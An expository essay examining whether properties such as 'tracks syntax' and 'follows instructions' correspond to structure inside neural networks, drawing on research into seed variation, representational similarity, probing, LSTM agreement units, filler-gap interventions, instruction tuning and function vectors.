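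Some of the variation in scores between seeds comes from the particular questions in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of BERT on recognizing paraphrases. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test questions, so most of the apparent difference between copies came from the choice of questions. For a larger BERT, nearly all of the variation would remain (2.08 points out of 2.24). McCoy and colleagues' range of 0% to 66% is far too wide for the choice of questions to explain.

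### Fifty language models

The copies of BERT shared most of their starting weights. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), both the starting weights and the order of the data varied with the random seed. The paper extended a set of language models to ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Models of the same size got similar scores, apart from two of the largest. The models' individual answers were much less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular answers, that means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Retraining a model of a given size therefore usually preserves roughly how many questions it gets right, but often changes which ones.

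In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five random seeds at each size. The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then less alike as they began to use context, although all were still improving. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been before training. By the end, models trained from different seeds differed less on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. This is some evidence that grammatical regularities depend less on the seed than other things a model learns.

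Models trained with different seeds mostly get similar scores on direct tests of grammar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) covers 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training setup, each with three seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.020, though in a tenth of the combinations it was 0.160 or more. Small effects are less reliable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether it helps to train a model on artificial strings of brackets first. This raised the average score on general tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher who used only one seed could have concluded either that brackets help with grammar or that they slightly hurt it.

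### Comparing distances

Networks with different weights may still arrange their inputs in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to check this without matching individual units. For each network, we treat the hidden activations for an input as a point and measure the distance between every pair of points. We then correlate the two lists of distances. These are the lists for networks 1 and 2 from the XOR example.

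| Pair of inputs | Distance in network 1 | Distance in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2.24 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

The correlation is −0.89, which fits the earlier conclusion that the two networks use different methods. A copy of network 1 with its hidden units swapped has a correlation of exactly 1 with the original. Doubling the first hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the function but lowers the correlation to 0.98, so the measure is slightly affected by a difference that doesn't matter.

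Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with different input codes and numbers of hidden units on the same categorization task and found that the networks' hidden layers ended up similar. Unlike the regions of weight space that store a sentence, their similarity measure therefore applies across networks with different input codes.

In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a similar method for comparing brains with models, where it is also hard to match units to recordings. But two systems can have similar distances for different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers may have reached contradictory findings about vision networks and primate brains by mistakenly inferring shared mechanisms from such similarities.

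### Lining up the weights

Reordering the units can reveal similarities in the weights themselves. Averaging network 2 with a copy whose hidden units were swapped produced a network that outputs 0 for every input. If we swap the units back first, the average is network 2. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) gave three algorithms for finding a suitable order in trained networks. After reordering, they could move in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained image classifiers without any increase in errors. They argued that trained networks often lie in nearly a single basin of low loss, apart from the order of their units.

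They also gave a counterexample. Nobody trained Networks 1 and 2, but they show how the claim can fail. Whichever order we choose for the hidden units, averaging the two networks' weights gives a network that outputs 0.75 for (1, 1), where the right answer is 0.

The weights of separately trained language models seem harder to align than those of vision models, according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026). Still, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports low-error straight paths between independently trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Reordering alone wasn't enough, so the alignment also had to use other weight changes that leave the network's outputs the same.

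One such change is a rotation of the residual stream, the shared list of activations through which a transformer's layers communicate. Under certain conditions, we can rotate the coordinates of this list and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the output. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one 70-million-weight model and applied it to a second model trained from a different random seed. The autoencoder reconstructed the second model's activations worse than a constant would have. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models, it did nearly as well on the second as on the first. Such differences are like the color of a corkscrew in Polger and Shapiro's example, and they don't support the kind reading.

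McCann, an independent researcher, concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function, but this is too strong for these models, which come from the family whose answers matched only moderately across seeds. For a smaller transformer, McCann also used the network trained from one seed to predict the effect of disabling each part of the network trained from another. Predicted and actual effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, so similar activations did not mean that corresponding parts mattered equally.

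Individual hidden units are less alike across training runs. A rotation would usually change what they compute, because the activation formula applies to each unit separately. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models trained from five random seeds on 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of the units had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing these few units significantly increases the model's errors.

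In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of models trained from other random seeds. In one type of eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights toward zero, made heads much more similar across seeds. Engineers' training choices therefore partly determine how similar two copies are inside, and Bali and colleagues note that such choices may have no appreciable effect on performance.

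The clearest evidence of different methods comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the training settings and starting weights could lead these networks to learn different methods, and that some networks used more than one at once. These networks are a good example of multiple realization even by Polger and Shapiro's standard.

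### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and applied it across different architectures, and even between image networks and text networks. They suggested that this happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of the world.

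In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the apparent trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Many measures give higher scores to longer lists of activations, even when the two models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

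To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They then counted only similarity above what shuffled pairs produce. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The models still matched on which items are close neighbors, but not on how far apart those items are. Chance has little effect on a measure based on neighbors. If we compare each item's ten nearest neighbors among 1,001 items, unrelated models will share 1% of them on average, however large the models are.

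The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the best match over all layers can remove the trend, and they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

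Architecture also makes representations similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity, on one common measure, of 0.864 for untrained models with random weights and only 0.612 for trained ones. The trained models had 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and their representations were most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Even so, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what models converge to.

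*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. The challenge to the kind reading doesn't depend on that inference, because networks with different weights can still place the same inputs near each other. But this similarity is a property of their activations on a chosen set of inputs, so it is higher-level than the weights and lower-level than "follows instructions". It would have to predict something about behavior to be more than a curiosity, and the results on hard problems are not encouraging.

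### Laws about models

Some generalizations cover many models without mentioning the value of any weight. The best known are scaling laws. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the prediction error of language models:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Doubling N shrinks the middle term by about 21%. The constants depend on the data and the type of model, but not on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the relation between size and performance seems to hold across seeds.

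The two exceptions among Van der Wal and colleagues' 410-million-weight models fit Fodor's account of laws that fail when something goes wrong at a lower level. In both runs, the error suddenly jumped during training, and statistics of the weights, such as their size and spread, went through an unusual sequence of stages. The researchers could pick out the two bad runs using stages they had defined from models with only 31 million weights. Ten runs are not many, and the method needed most of a run before it worked, but it uses a pattern in the weights that carries over from one size of network to another.

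METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a different regularity, the growth of models' "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold per year. Over the whole period since 2019, it had doubled about every 196 days, which is less than fourfold per year. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached.

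Scaling laws have a better claim than METR's trend to be laws of a special science. They predict what would happen if we trained a larger model in the same way, and researchers can check by training one. METR's trend relates the horizon to release date, but delaying a finished model's release by a year would not make it capable of longer tasks. The horizon grows because developers spend more on computing and improve their methods, and if they stopped, the trend would presumably stop too. The trend summarizes what developers have achieved so far, and it can support forecasts for as long as they carry on in the same way.

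### Which results favor the kind reading?

Variation between seeds does not by itself support the kind reading. The higher-level predicate must also be projectable, meaning that observed cases support inferences about new ones, and "scores 84% on MNLI" is not. The narrower description, "goes by word overlap", had a counterpart in the weights, at least among copies of one pretrained model. The largest-number networks and the models that differ mainly by a rotation also count against the kind reading.

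Modular-addition networks provide some evidence that a generalization can hold across networks whose weights share no pattern, since they get the same sums right by different methods. But there are only two or three methods, so a description of the weights could list them all. Few units match between separately trained copies of GPT-2, which supports the same claim, but only for properties of single units. Scaling laws may be the most promising example, because they support predictions about models that nobody has trained yet, and no one has found a pattern in the weights that explains why they hold. This is only weak evidence that no such pattern exists, because researchers have looked for shared structure mostly in models with well under a billion weights, and the developers of many of the largest models keep the weights secret.

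## Does "tracks syntax" correspond to anything inside a language model?

Scaling laws relate a model's size to how well it predicts text, but they don't describe what the model has learned about language, such as whether it tracks syntax. A model tracks syntax if its predictions depend on a sentence's grammatical structure and not only on nearby words. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb such as "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

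### Testing agreement

The usual test is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of them grammatical. A model passes if, after "The keys to the cabinet", it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers also vary whether each noun is singular or plural. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will then be right whenever the two nouns agree in number and wrong whenever they don't, while one that always prefers plural verbs will be right half the time in either case.

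Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made this a standard test in 2016. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the first results were mixed, but that by 2018 two groups had found near-human performance in LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Other researchers suspected that the networks were using simpler rules, such as making the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence. "The keys to the cabinet are" can't rule that out, because "keys" is both the first noun and the subject. "For the guest, the keys to the cabinet are" would be a better test, because the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both singular.

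The current dispute is more about what language models' good grammar shows than about whether they produce it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) describes a camp that considers the models irrelevant to theories of human language but still grants that their linguistic performance is impressive. On harder tests, such as those with phrases moved from their usual place ("What did the student make?"), models have done well in English but less consistently in Norwegian and Dutch.

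Good scores alone don't show how a model gets them. A model could pass agreement tests with or without a part that represents subjects, just as Dennett's bars could come from a program with or without a rule for bars.

### A tree in the activations

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is linked directly to "are", while "cabinet" is linked to "to", which is linked to "keys".

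| Word | Words away from "are" | Links away from "are" in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys | 4 | 1 |
| to | 3 | 2 |
| cabinet | 1 | 3 |

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a network's activations contain these tree distances. They used a probe, a small model trained to read a stated property from another network's activations. If h_i is the list of activations for word i, the probe's distance between words i and j is

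d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²,

where B is a table of numbers and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of the resulting list. B is the same for every sentence. Training picks the B that brings these distances as close as possible to those in a collection of sentences that people have parsed.

Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose B places "keys" at (0, 0, 0), "are" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (0, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (0, 1, 1). Each link is then at right angles to the others, so squared distances add up along the path. The squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as in the table.

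Hewitt and Manning found a suitable B for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model built from LSTMs, but not for their baselines, such as activations that ignore a word's context. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the work, gives four BERT examples with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together, but the trees also contained mistakes no parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb. The probe might simply have matched singular with singular, since its input included the verb, but the result was much the same when the verb had the wrong form.

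These distances omit part of the grammar. They can show that "keys" and "are" are linked, but *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that they were not designed to represent the type or direction of the link. Agreement depends on the type, because the verb agrees with its subject, "keys". Hewitt and Manning's second probe, which estimates how deep each word is in the tree, supplies the direction but not the type.

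The trees also come from a particular theory of grammar. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits the same kind of probe to every layer of a model using one standard set of trees, then uses the distances to test a distinction from a different theory.

### Did the probe learn the grammar itself?

A probe is trained on the correct labels, so it may learn to compute them instead of reading them from the network. If the activations identify each word, a flexible enough probe can learn from its training data that "cabinet" is a noun, even if the network doesn't use the category "noun". The flexible maps that aligned almost any algorithm with almost any network had the same problem.

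In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "cabinet" might always be labeled 12 and "keys" always 31. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe that does well on the control task must have memorized them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

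| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The real scores are almost identical, but the large nonlinear probe could have memorized most of its answers. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of this size scored 92.3% on real links and 93.0% on arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Manning's probe is linear, which limits how much it can memorize, and it failed on the baselines, which is further evidence that the trees did not come from the probe itself.

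*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions how selectivity is interpreted. It tested a new kind of probe that got 74.48% on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations can also contribute, because those that make words easy to identify help any probe look up a random label. Hewitt and Liang had noticed something similar in ELMo. Linear probes labeled parts of speech slightly better from its first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify there. Low selectivity therefore doesn't establish the source of a probe's success or prove that the activations lack grammar.

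### Units that remember the subject

Even a perfect probe can only show that information is present. A network could encode in its activations whether the subject is singular or plural and never use that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the predictions change too.

Lakretz and colleagues took an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, set each of its 1,300 hidden units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the agreement tests. Zeroing either of two units had an unusually large effect on the results.

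| Sentence | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | fell by under 10 points |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | fell by under 10 points | 54.2% |
| The boy greets… | 100% | fell by under 10 points | fell by under 10 points |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. Each is needed mainly when something separates the subject from the verb.

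A unit in an LSTM has a stored value, which changes at every word according to

new value = f · old value + i · incoming value,

where f (the "forget gate") and i (the "input gate") are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes. Take some invented figures. Suppose that "keys" sets the stored value to −1, that "to" and "the" bring in 0, and that "cabinet" brings in +1. If f = 0.95 and i = 0.05 throughout, the value after "cabinet" is about −0.81, so the network still has a record of the plural subject. If both gates are at 0.5, the value is +0.375, and "cabinet" has replaced "keys".

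Something therefore has to keep the gates at the right values until the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each word. One of these, unit 1150, became more and more active between the subject and the main verb, then dropped sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and its connections to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes f toward 1 and i toward 0, as the example requires.

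The last step of this argument uses the weights. The strength of the unit's connections is evidence for the grammatical description, because a unit that tracks the span from subject to verb ought to have strong connections if the network uses it for agreement. The key findings also held for copies of the network trained from other seeds.

But the same network also contains ten units that track whether the most recent noun was singular or plural. They help in short sentences but give the wrong answer when a noun of a different number comes between the subject and the verb. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that units 776 and 988 were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suggested that interference from the ten units might cause these errors. If so, the network both tracks the subject and follows a crude rule about nearby words, and it makes errors when the crude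 rule overrides the subject tracking.

### Removing and shifting grammatical information

In transformers, researchers more often intervene on a direction in the activations than on a single unit. One method finds the direction that a linear probe uses to detect a property, deletes it, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe can detect the property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this method to Woodward's account of causes, because the method changes one factor and is meant to leave the others unchanged. But the deleted directions may also carry other information, and losing it may hurt the model's performance.

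*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out what different experiments can establish. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a grammatical feature. If removing this information makes the model perform worse, the model was using it. If shifting the activations toward the right value makes the model perform better, the earlier error came from a wrong value, and we have some reason to say that the model misrepresented the sentence. One such experiment improved a model's grammatical agreement. Other researchers found that BERT uses information about where relative clauses begin and end when it chooses a verb form, as English grammar requires.

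In 2023, Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen reported that linear encodings of the subject's number determine which verb form a transformer predicts. Daria Kryvosheieva and colleagues reported in 2025 that a large language model uses the same units for different types of agreement.

### One mechanism for seven constructions?

Linguists group together some sentences that look very different. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. The same is true of "the boy" in "It was the boy that the man liked". Linguists call the displaced phrase the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Most theories of grammar hold that sentences with fillers and gaps have much in common, but a language model could have learned each type separately.

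Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this with seven constructions and the Pythia models. They used pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs a continuation like "him". Write s for the activations at some point in the first sentence and b for those at the same point in the second. They looked for a single direction a, of length 1, such that replacing b with

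b + (s·a − b·a)a

makes the model end the second sentence with a period too. This is an interchange intervention on a causal abstraction with one variable, "a filler is present". Everything about b stays the same except its value along a. They trained the direction on some constructions and tested it on others.

They measured the effect as the rise in the log odds of the new ending. A rise of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, and a rise of 10 by about 22,000. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, with the same endings but no filler. Directions trained on filler-gap sentences had significantly larger effects on the other filler-gap constructions than on either control.

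Whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what") also mattered a great deal. The usual grammatical accounts give no reason for this, but Boguraev and colleagues expected it because hearing a sentence structure influences people more when the next sentence shares some of its words. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the type of filler made more difference at the verb than the type of construction. The fitted regression implies an average rise there of about 10.8 for a construction left out of training if both sentences have the same type of filler, but only about 7.1 for a construction included in training if one filler is a person and the other a thing. At the filler itself, leaving a construction out of training halved the rise, from about 4.0 to 2.0, even when the types of filler matched.

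Two other exceptions, embedded questions and relative clauses, may depend on how common a construction is. They gained little from directions trained on other constructions, and they are the most common of the seven, with 308 and 504 cases in a collection of 16,622 sentences, compared with six for sentences like "Actually, the boy, the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model develops separate mechanisms for common constructions, then reuses them for rarer ones that are similar enough. This is plausible, but it is based on only seven constructions, two of which they had to explain as special cases. Directions trained on sentences with one clause also worked poorly in the middle of sentences with two.

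Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the experiment on a much smaller model, trained on about 100 million words meant to resemble what a child hears by about age 12. After 1 million tokens of training, the effect was close to zero. After 100 million, it was 10.6 within questions and 9.8 within fronted phrases like "The author, the teacher liked". The effect also carried over between the two constructions, but less strongly. A direction trained on fronted phrases had an effect of 7.8 on questions, and one trained on questions had an effect of 6.2 on fronted phrases. Desai and Nair had predicted that transfer would be stronger from the common construction to the rare one. The difference disappeared with further training.

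They conclude that the model learned something shared but still tied to particular constructions and types of word, and that it needed far more text than children do. Children are sensitive to fillers and gaps by about 18 months, but the model showed only a weak effect after 10 million tokens, an amount meant to match the input of a child between 2 and 5.

### Watching syntax appear during training

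A description of a network's insides is more convincing if it predicts something beyond the evidence we used to find it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran such a test in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) by following BERT through training. BERT learns by guessing hidden words in a text. In the finished model, some attention heads concentrate on words linked in the grammatical tree, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured how well they could reconstruct trees from these heads alone.

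This syntactic attention was weak for about the first 20,000 steps of training, then rose abruptly at about the same step in all three copies. Soon afterwards, scores began to climb on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs that covers many points of English grammar. Someone who had watched only the attention could have predicted that grammatical behavior was about to improve.

To test whether the behavior depends on the attention, Chen and colleagues trained other copies with either a penalty or a reward for attention between grammatically linked words. These are the results after 100,000 steps.

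| Training | Error in guessing hidden words | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities, but the table supports a weaker claim. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so the penalized copies kept about 70% of the ordinary copies' advantage over guessing. Linked words are often neighbors, so the penalty probably made it harder for the model to use nearby words of any kind, and part of the damage may have been unrelated to syntax.

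Rewarding syntactic attention made the model worse at guessing words and no better at grammar. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training seemed to help a little, though the benefit faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies that a model can learn early. They also found no correlation, across seeds, between how syntactic a copy's attention was and how well the copy performed. "Tracks syntax" therefore predicts when a copy will improve but not which copy will end up best.

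### Finding it without the concept

All these researchers knew some grammar before they started. The probes were fitted to parsed sentences, the penalty in Chen and colleagues' experiment requires a list of linked words, and Boguraev and colleagues had to sort their sentences by whether they contained a filler. This leaves open whether someone who had never heard of syntax could have found the same things.

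They could have found some of them. The sudden improvement in BERT shows up in its overall error, which is measured without reference to grammar. The strong connections from unit 1150 to the two number units stand out in a table of weights. A patient reader could work out that unit 1150 makes the other two hold their values and later lets them change. That would explain, purely in terms of weights, how the network keeps information.

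The reader would still not know in general when unit 1150 becomes active. They could work it out from the weights for any given sentence, and could list thousands of cases. But to say what the cases have in common, they would need something like "from the subject until its verb". Dennett's scientists were in a similar position, since they could trace every string through the second box but didn't know what the "red" strings shared. The reader might arrive at the concept by studying the list, but they would then have reinvented part of English grammar.

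This supports a limited form of the explanation reading. The account of the gates explains why "cabinet" doesn't overwrite "keys", and the grammatical term explains why the same thing happens in sentences with different words, so neither replaces the other. This doesn't mean the grammar is missing from the weights, because whether a search requires a concept depends partly on who is searching. The concept also didn't determine what the researchers found. The usual theory of fillers and gaps doesn't predict any difference between "who" and "what", but the experiments found a large one.

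The results provide less evidence about the kind reading. Two units in an LSTM encode number, a direction in Pythia encodes the presence of a filler, and attention heads in BERT partly encode grammatical links. These look like different realizations, even by Polger and Shapiro's standard, but researchers also used a different method on each network and looked for different parts of grammar.

### Syntax or an approximation to it?

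One view is that such models only approximate syntax statistically. English speakers apply the same agreement rule to singular and plural subjects, but Lakretz and colleagues' network did worse on singular ones, perhaps because plural verb forms are more frequent in English. The effect of a filler depends on whether it is a person or a thing, and mechanisms that work within one clause carry over poorly to two. None of these networks "tracks syntax" if the phrase means applying one rule wherever it holds.

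Boguraev and colleagues reply that no one has settled how systematic behavior must be to count as following a rule. People make agreement errors too, and nearly all theories of syntax allow exceptions. A noisy mechanism in a model might be a poor copy of a human rule, or the human rule might be just as noisy. Their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they tested only models.

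The two views are compatible if they are about different questions. A model that learns from word statistics can still develop a unit that stays active from the subject to the verb, and its predictions then depend on grammatical structure in the sense defined at the start. Lakretz and colleagues' network met that definition while also containing ten units that followed the nearest noun. The evidence fits less well with the stronger claim that a model has a single general rule for displaced phrases.

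Whether these findings explain human language is a separate question. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that current models can show how grammar could be learned, but not how people learn it. In a 2023 paper they cite, Kodner and colleagues compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately without explaining their motion. The comparison may be fair as a point about people, but it is harder to defend as a point about the models themselves now that researchers can switch off unit 776 and see that the network stops tracking plural subjects.

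## Does "follows instructions" correspond to anything inside a language model?

Instruction following is harder to score than subject-verb agreement because instructions can ask for anything. A linguist can tell which verb form is right after "The keys to the cabinet" without knowing what the writer wanted. We can check whether a reply followed "Answer in under 50 words" by counting the words, but people may disagree about whether it followed "Be tactful". Researchers who look for instruction following inside a network therefore have to start with a version of it that they can measure.

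### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, contains only instructions that a program can check. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes 541 prompts that use 25 types of instruction, such as restrictions on capital letters or keywords. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), the program counts tokens or matches patterns, so the results are reproducible.

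The score still depends on what we count. Suppose a prompt asks for under 50 words and no commas, and the reply has 40 words and one comma. The model followed half of the instructions but failed the prompt. IFEval reports both the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts followed in full, each in a strict and a lenient version. In 2024, the 7-billion-weight InternLM2 model averaged 48.5% across these four scores, and newer models have scored above 90%.

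A model can also comply by accident. One that always writes short answers will pass "under 50 words" even if the instruction has no effect on it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests for this by giving a model the same input with two different instructions. For example, the first could ask whether a film review is positive, and the second could ask for the opposite of the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer both times can do the task but has ignored the second instruction. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses eight kinds of instruction that go against habits from training, such as writing code without comments or giving a wrong answer on purpose.

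### Training without instructions

A base model has only learned to continue text. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may write "Give me a recipe for cake", because requests often come in lists. Instruction tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

−log p(response | instruction)

over many pairs of instructions and responses, which makes each response more probable after its instruction.

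Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without the matching instructions. They also trained other copies, each on one narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. A language model then compared each copy's replies to ordinary requests with those of an instruction-tuned copy. A win rate of 50%, after correcting for length, would mean the two were equally good.

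| Training data | Win rate against the instruction-tuned copy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

The copy trained on poems gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how US states got their names. The copy trained on chess mostly produced more chess games.

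Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the 43.3% arises because the base model already links instructions to suitable responses. The base model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to the response for some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned copy (77.4%). It may still never produce the right response, because it assigns a far higher probability to something else, such as another request. Training on any sensible kind of response would then be enough to make the right one the most probable.

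Hewitt and colleagues tested how simple the missing step could be by writing three rules by hand. The rules make the end of the reply gradually more likely, discourage repeated words, and raise or lower the scores of 15 particular words and symbols. At every step, a program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the rules' probability for it, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the rules score one token 4 points above another, its odds against the other are multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of its comparisons, although the researchers say that only one of the three sample replies they print is really a good answer.

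These results may be only weak evidence for multiple realization, and so for the kind reading, even though many forms of training led to one behavior. Every copy started from the same base weights. If those weights already linked instructions to responses, the copies probably share that link, and the different forms of training would be different ways to switch on one mechanism.

The rules change no weights, so a system that rarely gives a useful reply and one that often does can have the same weights. To determine whether a system follows instructions, we therefore need to describe both its weights and how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

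Developers may also have included instructions in the text used to train the base model. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, but they got similar results with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included instructions.

### A task as a list of activations

If base models can already distinguish between tasks, their activations should contain some sign of it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for such a sign in models given examples instead of instructions. A prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:" should produce "dry".

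They recorded the average output of every attention head on prompts like this. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They put the heads' average outputs back one at a time and measured how much each raised the probability of the right answer. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they chose the ten heads with the largest effects across many tasks and added up those heads' average outputs for one task. The resulting list of numbers is that task's function vector.

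They then added the vector to the activations about a third of the way through the model. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
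| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the last layers had much less effect, so the vector probably doesn't contain the answer. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program, which the rest of the program uses to find what to run.

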